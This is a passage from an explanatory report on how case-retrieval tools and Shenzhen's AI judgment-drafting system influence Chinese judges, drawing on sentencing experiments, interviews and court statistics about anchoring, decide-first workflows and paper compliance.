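An experiment can hold the case constant and change only what people see. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 94 postgraduate students specialising in criminal law, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam, for *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023). The researchers dropped five who finished in under 30 minutes, because a pilot had shown that nobody could do the work properly that fast.

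Each student sentenced four defendants, for injury, robbery, rape and murder, after reading six similar cases for each. The researchers ranked the available cases by severity and drew the six at random from different parts of the ranking. One group saw three light and three moderate cases, a control group saw two each of light, moderate and harsh cases, and a third group saw three moderate and three harsh cases. The researchers assigned students to groups separately for each crime. The table shows the average sentences in months.

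| Crime | Lighter cases | Balanced mix | Harsher cases | Sentence in the real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

Seeing harsher cases rather than a balanced mix raised the average sentence by 12.5 months for robbery (34%, p = 0.024), 4.7 months for rape (14%, p = 0.042) and 26.4 months for murder (20%, p = 0.008). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the cases shown made no difference. The rise for injury was not statistically significant. Testing four crimes makes a chance finding more likely, and a simple correction for this lowers the usual limit from 0.05 to 0.0125, which only the murder result meets. For robbery, the comparison between the lighter and harsher lists is more convincing, with a gap of 16.7 months and a p-value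 that rounds to zero.

Lighter cases had no significant effect on any of the crimes, but they may still have influenced students. For rape, the lighter list lowered the average sentence by 3.5 months, not much less than the 4.7 months the harsher list added. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. Harsh examples may well influence people more than lenient ones, but this experiment is too small to show it.

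Some students also moved in the opposite direction from the cases they saw. In the injury case, ten students chose supervision or short-term detention, the lightest punishments available. Six of them had seen the harsher list, four the balanced mix and none the lighter list. All ten said in interviews that the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some reasoned that because much more serious conduct in the cases on screen had led to sentences of under a year, this defendant deserved something milder than prison. A reference case can therefore influence a decision even when the person departs from it.

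The last column of the table weakens the case for treating influence as a mistake. For injury, rape and murder, the students who saw harsher cases gave average sentences closer to the real court's than the control group did. For rape, their average was within about a third of a month of the court's. The court may have been wrong, and an average can hide many bad individual sentences. But the experiment gives no reason to assume that the students would have sentenced better without the harsher cases.

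The participants were students with no caseload, no superior and no real defendant to sentence. Wang and colleagues point out that most law students have no practical experience or standard training in sentencing. Real judges might have firmer views of what sentence a robbery deserves, or they might rely more on the search results because they have less time. The students took about 75 minutes on average to complete all four cases and a questionnaire.

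### Judges who follow precedents without citing them

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports a 2016 experiment with 48 judges who were attending academic writing classes in Zhejiang. The judges decided a fictional appeal adapted from a war-crimes case at the Yugoslavia tribunal, an area of law almost none of them knew. The question was whether a general was guilty of aiding crimes when the help had not been specifically directed at those crimes. The judges had up to 50 minutes, and the computer recorded which documents they read.

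Each judge received one of three precedents at random. One was directly on point and favoured the general. The other two were only loosely relevant, one for the general and one against. Six of the ten judges (60%) who received the precedent on point reversed the conviction, compared with three of 17 (18%) and three of 21 (14%) for the loosely relevant ones.

This is fairly close to the kind of log a court would need, because the judges with weak precedents show roughly what the others would have decided on their own. About 84% of the judges with weak precedents upheld the conviction. At that rate, about eight of the ten judges with the strong precedent would have upheld it without that precedent, but only four did. So about half of the judges who would have disagreed with the precedent seem to have followed it, and the rest departed from it. With only ten judges, this estimate is very rough,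 and the true share who depart from such a precedent could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their written reasons, and six of those did so to reject it. When the researchers excluded those 14, the differences between the groups stayed basically the same. At the time, the SPC didn't allow judges to cite earlier decisions other than its own guiding cases as a basis for judgment, so it isn't surprising that so few mentioned it. Researchers therefore can't measure the influence of search results by counting citations in published judgments. Judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first.

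In *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, Chen and Li (2018) used a much larger sample and a much shorter task. In 2015, they surveyed 407 judges from 19 courts about a woman who had killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. SPC guidance allowed leniency for victims of "long-term" abuse. Half of the judges also read that a Henan court had recently been lenient in a similar case, where the couple had lived together for two months.

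Of the 203 judges who read about the Henan case, 161 (79%) thought the leniency rule applied, compared with 145 of 204 (71%) in the control group (p = 0.026). However, knowing about the Henan decision had no detectable effect on the length of the sentence, so an earlier case can apparently change how a judge reads a vague rule without changing the punishment.

Judges who had passed the bar exam were more likely to follow the Henan court than those who hadn't. To explain the main result, Chen and Li suggest that the two months in the Henan case may have served as an anchor for what counts as "long-term", or that judges may want similar cases to have similar results. They also suggest an explanation specific to China, that judges may take an earlier decision nobody has overturned as a sign that superiors and political leaders will tolerate the same result.

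To see whether the judges' position explained the effect, Chen and Li gave the same problem to law students and analysed 385 responses. The Henan case influenced students and judges about equally.

### Influence, lost corrections and pressure

Three claims about Chinese judges and AI are easy to confuse: that recommendations influence judges' decisions, that this influence leads judges to drop justified objections, and, the strongest claim, that they drop those objections because of performance pressure.

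There is good evidence that earlier cases and prosecutors' recommendations influence legal decisions. Earlier cases changed decisions in three randomised experiments, two of them with real judges, and studies of real sentences suggest that prosecutors' recommendations also have an effect. The evidence for influence from AI is only moderate. None of these experiments compared a recommendation from software with the same recommendation from a person, and Wu and Lin's report of anchoring comes from fieldwork with prosecutors. But since a paragraph about a court in Henan swayed judges, 200 similar cases on a screen probably would too. The size of AI's influence in everyday work is unknown.

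There is only weak evidence that seeing a recommendation causes judges to drop justified objections. Testing this would require comparing judges who saw a recommendation known to be wrong with judges who didn't, and none of the three experiments did so. Liu and colleagues chose a legal question on which judges could reasonably disagree. For three of the four crimes Wang and colleagues studied, harsher references moved students' sentences closer to the real one. It is still plausible that judges drop some justified objections, since a judge who follows good recommendations will probably follow some bad ones too. But the benefit from the good ones could be larger, as in the example with 1,000 cases.

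The claim that performance pressure is the cause has the least support. The best evidence comes from interviews in *Conflict or cooperation*, which link evaluations and demands for efficiency to prosecutors and judges agreeing on sentences in advance. But the interviews concern prosecutors' recommendations, and some of the pressure falls on the prosecutors. Wu and Lin warn that a complex system gives officials someone else to blame if a sentence turns out to be wrong. This could make agreement more attractive, but they don't measure how often anyone uses that excuse.

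The experiments also show that recommendations can influence people without any performance pressure. Nobody scored the students on the sentences they chose. The judges in Chen and Li's survey answered anonymously, in sealed envelopes, and earlier cases still changed their decisions. Pressure could add to this influence in a working court, but an experiment without pressure can't show by how much.

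A court could test whether pressure makes judges more willing to agree with software, using data it probably already has. If it does, judges should override fewer recommendations in the last week of the month, when a court like Anxian's rushes to close cases, than in the first week. Judges may leave easy cases for the final rush, so researchers would have to compare similar cases. They would also need to check whether the missing overrides would have been correct. A court could avoid the problem of differing cases by randomly giving some judges an extra month before their closing times count.

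## Does it help if the judge decides first and the AI writes afterwards?

In the experiments on earlier cases, people saw the reference before they decided, and it often changed their decisions. Judges in Shenzhen describe a different order, in which the judge reaches a preliminary decision, a language model drafts the reasons for it, and the judge edits the draft. The judge doesn't start from a verdict the machine has proposed. But the judge also no longer has to test whether the decision can be justified by writing out the reasons, and experiments with Chinese judges suggest that writing reasons removes some bias.

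### What Shenzhen's system does

The system went into use on 28 June 2024 after about a year of development. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) is an interview about it with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days. According to Liu, the city's intermediate court worked with a Chinese AI company and assigned 11 judges to the project full time, where they worked much like product managers. The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on laws, judicial interpretations, judgments, legal scholarship and the courts' own question-and-answer service. The first version handled civil and commercial cases, and the system now also covers criminal and administrative ones.

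The system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence the parties have submitted. It summarises the facts and lists the issues in dispute, then uses both to suggest questions for the hearing. The court thinks these questions mostly help less experienced judges.

During the hearing, the system also records and analyses what the parties say. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* quotes a senior judge, Fu Luqi, on a case in which the AI found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. Fu asked further questions, and the court resolved a long dispute in one hearing. This is a single favourable example from official media, but it shows the system does more than write up the result.

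The system mainly drafts the reasoning. Before writing, it searches an authoritative legal database and gives the model the provisions it finds, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory for their wording. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Liu says that invented law has become very rare and that many judges who use the system agree. He adds that there is less to look up because Chinese judgments rest on statutes and their reasoning doesn't cite past cases (the SPC's guiding cases are an exception).

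That evidence comes from interviews, not a measured error rate. Retrieval also can't prevent every legal mistake. A model can quote a real article of law correctly but apply it to the wrong facts, and a judge who checks only the citation will miss the error.

### Decide, generate, revise

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, argue that judges typically decide first, have AI write a draft, and then revise it. They expect this sequence to last however good AI becomes, because judges, not machines, are accountable for the result. Liu interviewed about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024, but the paper's account rests on a case study of one city, so it doesn't show how often judges follow the sequence.

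In the earlier anchoring example, a recommendation of 36 months moved a judge from 24 months to 32. If the judge has to choose first, the model drafts reasons for 24 months and the number 36 never appears, so the strongest remaining anchor is the judge's own first view.

Override rates are also much less useful when the judge decides first. The software proposes the arguments and wording, but the judge has already chosen the outcome. A judge who accepts every draft unchanged may never have deferred to the software on an outcome, but may also never have checked its reasoning.

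The danger is that the model can write reasons for almost any result. Suppose the judge chose the sentence partly out of dislike for the defendant. A judge who writes the reasons may find no legal ground for the sentence and change it. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". A language model will nearly always produce an opinion, so a judge who uses one may not discover the problem. Liu told HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", and that this might reduce judges' self-reflection.

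### What judges lose when they stop writing

According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, written reasons can discipline a judge in two ways. The act of writing should make the judge think harder, and the finished text makes the judge more accountable. AI drafting does much of the writing for the judge, but the judge remains accountable because they still sign a judgment that the parties can read and appeal.

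The best evidence on the effect of writing reasons comes from *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), a set of experiments with serving Chinese judges. According to an earlier version in Liu's dissertation, 145 judges from Zhejiang province took part during a training course in September 2016, using their laptops, tablets or phones.

In the case the judges read, three men robbed a woman in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back, carelessly hit it and fatally injured one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defence, and was therefore not guilty, or had gone too far and committed manslaughter. Some also read that she was an official, that the stolen money was a bribe and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. The bribe was irrelevant to self-defence, so any effect it had on their decisions was a bias.

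Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide directly, to write their reasons first, or to wait for one minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Gap in sentences | Gap in conviction rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years | 15.2 points |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years | −2.9 points |
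| Wait one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years | 14.3 points |

Among judges who decided directly, mentioning the bribe added more than a year to the average sentence (significant at the 1% level). Writing reasons first cut that gap by about three-quarters. In the dissertation, this reduction was significant only at the looser 10% level, though the published article describes the judges who wrote reasons first as significantly less affected. None of the gaps in conviction rates was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 25 judges in each group.

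Liu tested whether writing makes judges respond less to everything by using a second case in which the extra fact was a previous conviction, which the law does treat as a reason for a harsher sentence. Neither writing nor waiting reduced the conviction's effect. In the robbery case but not in the second one, judges were less confident in their decisions after writing or waiting, as one would expect if reflection had made them doubt an improper reaction.

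The published article includes an experiment that is closer to what happens in Shenzhen. Liu had judges delegate the writing of reasons, as some judges do with law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced bias. The helper represented a clerk, not a language model.

These experiments may overstate what a judge in Shenzhen loses by having AI write the draft. A judge who has read the file and held a hearing has already spent much longer on the case than someone deciding from a short text in a classroom. Waiting one minute narrowed the gap in sentences as much as writing did, so a judge who thinks carefully before asking for a draft may lose little. Where an assistant used to write the first draft, the judge had given up much of the check that writing provides before the court adopted AI.

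### What "mixed evidence" means

Liu and Li extend this argument to AI, proposing that having the judge decide first and the AI write afterwards may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" (偏见的回声) in the interview with Yicai. The AI's draft supports the first decision with selected information and a well-organised argument, so the judge feels more certain without having learned anything new. The effect could grow as models get better at writing reasons.

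Liu and Li tested the hypothesis in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. The experiment gave the hypothesis some support, but it does not prove whether AI drafting makes judges more biased. Results on bias can be mixed when an effect appears on one measure but not on another. In the 2016 experiment, for example, a minute's wait narrowed the gap in sentences but hardly changed the gap in convictions.

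Liu himself told Yicai in June 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence for his idea and that it was mostly a researcher's concern. His University of Hong Kong staff profile, *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, lists later work on AI in courts, including a 2026 article on how people value judicial reasoning written by AI, but no repeat of the experiment with judges.

There is some reason to expect that having AI write the reasons after the judge decides has only a small effect, because judges can justify a biased decision without AI. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found in experiments that Chinese judges who had been improperly influenced may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise the result. If judges' own reasons often hide a bias, handing the writing to a model removes only a weak check.

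But editing seems poorly suited to catching this kind of bias. In the 2016 study, 73% of the judges who answered said their emotions never influenced their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances. A judge who believes that has little reason to search a draft for signs of dislike, and a good model won't leave any. The draft will cite the right articles of law and give a plausible account of the facts, and its only fault will be that the judge might have decided otherwise for a more sympathetic defendant.

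### What the judge sees before deciding

Deciding first protects a judge from being swayed by the AI's verdict, but by the time the judge decides, the AI has already summarised the facts, listed the issues and suggested questions, any of which can influence the result.

Suppose a lender sues for 100,000 yuan. The borrower replies that 20,000 has been repaid and, near the end of a long statement, that the signature on one of the loan agreements is forged. The system lists repayment and interest as the issues but leaves out the signature. It bases its suggested questions on that list, so the judge asks about bank transfers and never about the signature. The judge then decides, without seeing a suggested verdict, that the borrower owes 80,000 yuan, and the model writes clear reasons for that figure. The judge decided before the model wrote the reasons, but the system's omission still determined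 the outcome.

This kind of influence would be hard to find afterwards. The file would contain a human decision, a draft that agrees with it and perhaps some human edits. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare the issues the system listed with those the parties raised.

A judge may also see similar cases before deciding. According to Newsgd, the system finds relevant precedents and similar judgments, and can generate reasoning to help during trials. If the judge reads any of this first, earlier cases again influence the decision, and the judgment may not mention them.

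The same functions can help the judge get the preliminary decision right. A senior judge who handles complex company cases told Liu that even someone who wrote down every fact could overlook a detail, but that the AI didn't forget. In the loan example, a better list of issues would have included a signature that a tired judge might have missed.

Some more invented numbers show how these effects could balance. Suppose that without AI, 80 of a judge's 1,000 preliminary decisions are wrong and the judge notices 30% of the mistakes while writing the reasons, leaving 56. With AI drafting, suppose the judge notices only 10% of the mistakes while editing. If the AI doesn't affect the preliminary decisions, 72 mistakes remain. If its summaries prevent 20 of the original mistakes, the judge starts with 60 and ends with 54, slightly fewer than without AI, despite the weaker check. If the summaries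 instead add 20 mistakes, 90 remain. Shenzhen has published no figures that would show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

### The sequence under a heavy caseload

Shenzhen's official figures show 744 cases per judge in 2025, and judges that busy have reason to shorten any step that takes time. If judges do some of their thinking while they write, part of the 55 minutes the system reportedly saves on each document was thinking time. In that case, an estimate that counts drafting separately from deliberation would understate how much deliberation is lost.

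It isn't clear whether the remaining five minutes include the judge's editing. If they do, the judge can hardly do more than read the draft once; otherwise, editing takes additional time. Spending 15 minutes on each of 744 drafts would take 186 hours a year, or about 9% of a 2,000-hour working year. A compulsory minute of reflection before each decision would take only about 12 hours a year.

Neither Liu nor the court describes anything in the system that prevents a judge from requesting a draft before deciding the case. Since the model drafts reasons for a given result, the judge must presumably indicate one, but it could be a quick guess rather than a considered decision. A judge might ask for a judgment in the lender's favour, find the draft convincing and keep it. The judge would then have used the draft to decide, even though they indicated the result before the AI wrote it.

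A judge could also ask the AI for a draft supporting each outcome and compare them. The AI would then be writing before the judge decides, but the decision might be better. Liu's dissertation cites a study in which car experts anchored less on a price when they had to talk about reasons against it. Two opposing drafts would at least show the judge such reasons, though they would also double the reading.

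It is unclear how the court checks any of this. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, told Newsgd that the system "ensures traceability throughout the process". This official claim could mean that the court keeps the judge's first decision, every version of the draft and the time spent on each, or only that it knows who approved the final text. Shenzhen doesn't appear to have published edit rates or time logs, and the published accounts don't mention a record of the decision that the judge can't change later.

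Without that record, a court can't tell whether a judge decided before or after reading the draft. The record would also let the court count how often judges changed their minds while editing. A very low rate would be a warning sign, but the court would need to compare it with the rate for judges who write their own reasons, since some of them rarely change their minds either.

Performance scores may further weaken the first step, the judge's own decision. *The debiasing paradox*, a comparison of Chinese and American rulings on investment contracts, argues that case-clearance evaluations, guidance from higher courts and scrutiny of published judgments together encourage Chinese judges to put less effort into independent analysis. In the disputes it covers, judges could treat an authoritative guidance document as a "safe strategy" because rulings that followed it were less likely to be reversed.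 The paper infers this effect from the incentives and does not measure effort. If it is right, a busy judge's preliminary decision may often be the standard answer for that type of case, and the AI will then supply good reasons for it even if the case is unusual.

### Can AI judge facts?

Liu expects the sequence to last at least ten years, for a technical reason as well as a legal one. He told Yicai that AI can't yet judge facts and is far from understanding complex evidence well enough to decide a case alone.

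The claim is too broad if it covers all work on facts. The system already summarises the parties' accounts, and in Fu's example it found contradictions between loan documents, which is part of deciding what happened. In 2026 the court added an AI agent that plans how to answer a judge's question and draws on the case file.

Tests of language models as judges also give fairly good results. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared trials run by AI agents with human performance. The AI judge did worst at keeping cross-examination within the law, but even there evaluators preferred it in 55% of cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* gave two fictional cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models and to 123 retired judges, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. But a consistent model can still be inaccurate,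 since it can make the same mistake every time.

None of this shows whether a model can tell that a witness is lying or a signature is forged. In a fictional sentencing case, the researchers supply the facts, and a simulated trial has no real witness to assess. Liu's claim is more plausible for disputes over whether a witness is truthful or a document is genuine. But he says the first version of Shenzhen's model was comparable in size to GPT-3.5, and models have improved a lot since then, so a ten-year forecast about their limits is risky. His legal argument is stronger, because China could keep judges responsible no matter how capable the models became.

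The sequence would also have a bigger drawback with a more capable model, because the judge never gets the model's independent opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the older GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. A model like that might help a judge notice an improper reaction to a defendant, but in Shenzhen's sequence the model receives the judge's decision and writes the argument for it.

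### From Shenzhen to 23 courts

The SPC has built the system's functions into its national case-handling platform. By 21 September 2026, 23 basic and intermediate courts in 11 provinces were testing them, according to Sina's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a post by a Guizhou broadcaster. According to the post, the next step is a wider trial, followed by a gradual national rollout. Zheng had reported in June that the system would go to courts in dozens more cities. The SPC also has its own language model, Faxin, which dates from November 2024 and is separate from Shenzhen's, according to the University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026).

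The post calls the trial's results very good but gives no figures for accuracy, editing or changed decisions. The official figures for Shenzhen itself are hard to reconcile. In late 2024, Newsgd reported that the system had been used in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. Shenzhen handles more than 700,000 cases a year. If 62% of them are civil or commercial, as they are nationally, 95% of two years' worth would be about 825,000, but Sina reports just over 600,000 cases after two years. Either use was below 95% for much of that time or the two figures measure different things. A case may count as assisted even if the judge opened only the summary, so neither figure shows how many judgments the AI drafted.

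Liu supports the rollout and told Yicai that the risks were small and the benefits large. Some judges in China and elsewhere already use commercial chatbots privately, and he would rather they used a system the court controls. But he expects the expansion to be expensive. Many judges in Shenzhen resisted the system at first because it took effort to learn, and some still see little use for it. Courts in parts of central and western China have lighter caseloads and may lack the electronic files the system needs, and Liu doubts that all of them need to use so much computing power.

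The practice of judges deciding before the AI drafts may also change as the tool spreads. In Shenzhen, 11 judges helped build the tool and researchers have watched its use from the start. Judges elsewhere will receive the software without that history, and the Shenzhen guide that would block suggested judgments doesn't bind them. Unless the national platform makes judges record a decision before they can open a draft, whether they decide first will depend on their habits and on how many other cases are waiting.

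## When do judges ignore the tools or comply only on paper?

Some Chinese judges don't use the courts' AI tools, and some comply with a rule on paper while defeating its purpose. Interviews and field research document both practices but don't show how common they are. Both cast doubt on the official claim, which Chen reported in 2022, that AI has a role in every verdict.

### How many judges use the tools?

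Properly measuring judges' use of AI requires a survey with a known sample, such as the US survey described in LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Researchers at Northwestern University randomly selected 502 federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly.

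Even this survey leaves a lot of room for doubt, because 390 of the 502 judges didn't reply. If 68 of the 112 who did had used AI, the share among all 502 could be anywhere from 14% to 91%. The extremes are unlikely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply.

A comparable survey of Chinese judges is hard to find. There are interview reports, most of which don't state their samples, and official counts of what the software has produced. According to *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 article, a trial support system from Hebei's high court handled 110,000 cases and generated 780,000 documents in less than a year. That is about seven documents per case, so many were probably notices and forms. The count doesn't show how many judges used the system or how many of the documents they kept.

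### Complaints from 2019

The most specific complaints appear in *热与冷* ("hot and cold"), an essay by Sichuan University law professor Zuo Weimin (2019) on the gap between official enthusiasm for legal AI and its use in courts. Judges in one city told Zuo that their court's similar-case system didn't find close matches. Its cases came from only a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and clustered in certain years. Many judges used commercial search platforms on the open internet instead. In Jiangsu, some judges in basic courts said they had never used the province's smart trial system.

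Zuo Weimin doesn't say how many judges took part, so we can't calculate a usage rate from these interviews. They suggest that poor results explain some of the low use, because the judges who gave up on the official tool still wanted past cases and were willing to look elsewhere. The Jiangsu judges' reasons are unknown, and they may have been too busy to learn the system.

Low use of an official tool also doesn't mean that judges ignored past cases. Gu Peidong (2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应*, described a quiet but widespread rise in the spontaneous use of precedents by participants in lawsuits, and linked it to the online publication of judgments and gaps in the written law. Each side had a selfish reason to find more helpful cases than its opponent. A judge who never opened the court's search tool might therefore have read the same precedent in a lawyer's submission.

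These accounts are now out of date, and the courts can now fix at least the gaps in coverage. In January 2024 they opened a national library of judgments that only court staff can search, on the courts' private network, according to Yicai. Finding close matches is harder. *类案检索技术研究综述* (2024), a technical review of similar-case retrieval, found that most platforms were still at an early stage and lacked stable algorithms that could explain their results. But language models have improved so much since then that this assessment may be out of date too.

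Judges also have less freedom to avoid the tools. Since 2020 they have had to run a search in some cases, and the Supreme People's Court is now building AI functions into the national platform judges use to handle cases. Judges who once had to open a separate program may now see its output while doing other work. This probably exposes them to more recommendations, though nobody seems to have published figures on whether they read them.

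### Who uses the system in Shenzhen?

Liu Zhuang interviewed judges and developers in Shenzhen in the second half of 2024 and has stayed in touch with them since. Liu told Yicai that most judges who resisted the system at first changed their minds after trying it and began using it often. The group interviewed was small and included people who built the system, so "most" can't be turned into a percentage.

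Judges who specialised in small-loan cases remained uninterested. These cases seldom need complicated reasoning, so a tool that drafts reasoning is of little use to these judges.

That is a useful exception to the idea that a heavy caseload makes judges lean on AI. Small-loan cases are repetitive and plentiful, and the judges who hear them have every reason to save time. If pressure alone produced reliance, they should be among the system's keenest users. A likely explanation is that they already have standard wording that works, so opening the system would only add a step. Pressure should increase the use of a tool only where the tool is quicker than what the judge already does. (This is an inference from Liu's account, which has no figures on drafting time by type of case.)

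Judges disagreed about how useful the system was in very complex cases. Some thought it could do little with them, and one found it of limited practical use for cases that were too simple or too complex. But judges with years of experience in company disputes had already used it to draft reasons in many complicated cases.

The two groups may mean different things by "complex". A company dispute can involve hundreds of documents but depend on familiar law, and software that keeps track of every detail is valuable there. When a case raises a new legal question, the software has fewer examples to draw on. Before large language models arrived, Shuai Yinan (2020) found in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* that AI systems struggled to recognise and reason about complex, high-profile and novel cases. Liu's interviews don't separate cases with many facts from cases with new law, so this explanation is a guess.

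Some of this variation may not last. A court vice-president told Liu that AI could make strong judges stronger, because those who were good with it would decide cases faster and the others would fall behind. In a court that compares its judges' closing times, a judge who avoided the system for sound reasons would start to look slow. Judges would still have the right to decline AI, but doing so would count against them in their appraisals.

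### Compliance on paper

The clearest examples of paper compliance concern deadlines. Fan collects several from earlier research on how judges and courts deal with time limits.

Some courts stop accepting cases near the end of the year, although reform documents forbid it, so that fewer cases are still open when the annual figures are finalized. Some judges start a case in summary procedure, which lets them shorten the preparation and part of the hearing, and then convert it to ordinary procedure before closing it. Others have the parties sign a consent to mediation when the case is filed, which lets the judges later exclude days from the official count. Because the rules are vague about when excluded periods begin and end, judges can also deduct too many days, or deduct days for something that never happened.

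In each of these examples, the figures make the court's handling of the case look better than it was. A dispute that took eight months can appear to have met a six-month limit, and a person whose case the court refused in December is missing from that year's figures.

A panel worried about liability can also refer some difficult cases to the adjudication committee. If the panel disagreed with a tool's recommendation, the record would then show the committee's decision, and the panel would not have to defend overriding the tool.

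Reporting a case to court leaders can hurt a judge's closing rate, so some judges keep cases they should have reported. Others report cases that the panel could have decided. Both groups are responding to the appraisal and liability rules, and which way a judge leans presumably depends on whether they worry more about delay or blame.

None of this evidence concerns AI recommendations directly. It shows that judges and courts adapt to being measured, often in ways the designers of the measures didn't want. Judges probably adapt to alerts too, but how they do so remains undocumented.

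### Three judges and the same sentence

In the invented theft case, the software predicts a sentence of 20 months and issues a warning for anything outside 14 to 26. Suppose three judges each impose 16 months. The first never looks at the similar cases and thinks 16 is right. The second studies them, finds them too harsh and settles on 16. The third thinks the defendant deserves 10 months but chooses 16 to stay well above the 14-month warning threshold.

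All three files contain a 16-month sentence and no alert. The first judge ignored the tool and the second overrode it. The third added six months to the sentence because of the software, but a simple count would record another override because the sentence still differed from the average.

Judges don't always do their own searches for similar cases. In Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022), someone who searched on judges' behalf explains that the results usually went to the judge's assistant, who checked them thoroughly before passing them on. There is nothing improper about this, but a search log would show a careful search even if the judge never read the results.

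The text of the judgment may not distinguish the second judge from the first either. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, judges can't use a reference case from the People's Court Case Database as the basis of a judgment, but they can rely on it when thinking through the case and the reasoning, apparently without citing it.

Alert rates are just as ambiguous. In the invented court from earlier, 30 of 1,000 drafts contained errors and 60 departed from the norm for good reasons. The system flagged two-thirds of each group, 60 drafts in all. Suppose a year later it flags only 40. Judges may have eliminated all 30 errors and kept their 60 justified departures, two-thirds of which it still flags. Or they may have made the same 30 errors and given up half of the justified departures, so that the system flags 20 drafts from each group. The alert rate falls from 6% to 4% in both cases, but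 in the second, 30 people receive a standard sentence despite unusual facts in their favour.

Researchers could look for defensive drafting by checking whether prison sentences cluster just inside the limit. In the theft example, defensive drafting would produce unusually many sentences of 14 or 15 months and unusually few of 12 or 13. Judges also like round numbers, so researchers would have to compare the pattern with sentences from before the alerts began.

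That comparison has become harder to make from outside the courts. Yicai reports that the number of judgments posted online each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then rose to 11 million in 2025. Sentencing patterns in the published judgments could change simply because the courts chose to publish different cases. Zuo Weimin warned before the fall that few judgments were published for some types of case, such as official corruption, and that the deliberations and internal trial reports behind the judgments weren't public.

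A system that refers disputed cases to a court's leadership would leave better evidence of when judges ignore it. According to *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Shanghai's 206 system alerts a judge whose decision differs greatly from those of higher courts, and if the judge insists, it forwards the case to the court president for discussion. The article mentions a threshold of 85% but leaves unclear what the percentage measures. If the system works this way, Shanghai's courts could count the judges who insisted. To count those who changed their decisions, the courts would also have to keep the drafts written before the alert.

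### How much control do the systems provide?

Researchers disagree about how tightly the technology binds judges. Papagianneas studied the oversight platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin in "Drawing Justice into a 'Digital Iron Cage'". The iron cage is the sociologist Max Weber's image for a bureaucracy whose rules trap the people inside it. Jia Yu (2024), then president of Shanghai's high court, presented similar capabilities as an achievement in *论数字法院*. In this official account, digital courts use models in every area of trial and enforcement to review quality continuously and warn of risks, while the judge keeps the leading role.

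Zuo Weimin judged that many of the functions described in publicity material had not become established in practice, and that Chinese courts were basically not yet using AI that could predict decisions. Even Shanghai's 206 system mostly checked whether evidence met formal requirements and had trouble assessing its substance, according to an earlier assessment that Zuo cites. Five years later, Xiao, Ji and Niu still found many faults in similar-case platforms.

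Fan argues that constant visibility puts pressure on judges, but a manager he interviewed said that trial management often felt powerless. Fan attributes this partly to weak incentives and partly to courts having fewer layers of management and more cases. A court can't follow every judge through every case, so it sets guidance in advance and relies on software to monitor judges in the background.

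Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of evidence each side uses, since a platform can be ambitious in its plans and still disappoint in use. Papagianneas worked mainly from documents, and his dissertation covers 2013 to 2022, so it is strongest on what the courts wanted the systems to do. Zuo Weimin heard from judges about what the tools failed to do, but only in a few places and before 2019.

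Some tools are also easier to avoid than others. Judges can choose not to open a search tool, and most of Zuo Weimin's evidence of low use concerns tools of this kind. They don't have that choice with automatic alerts or with platforms that hold back a judgment until a leader approves it. The complaints from 2019 are therefore weak evidence that judges can escape supervision today.

Controlling timing also takes much less technical skill than controlling results. Software can detect a late case by comparing two dates, but detecting a wrong sentence requires analyzing what happened and why it matters. Courts probably had firm control over the pace of cases well before their software could usefully assess the merits, although judges' tricks with time limits show that this control had gaps.

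The tools' role also varies by city. Yicai reports that Shanghai's approach concentrates on correcting errors, Suzhou's breaks cases down into standard elements, and Shenzhen's assists the judge from filing to enforcement. Judges are more likely to use the software for checking in Shanghai and for drafting in Shenzhen.

Judges don't necessarily have more freedom when the software is weak. An alert based on a poor match can require the same explanation as an accurate one, and the judge has to take time to respond if a superior takes it seriously. Better software would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also make the remaining alerts harder to dismiss, even when the judge is right.

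## Do overseers elsewhere override more, and does pressure explain the difference?

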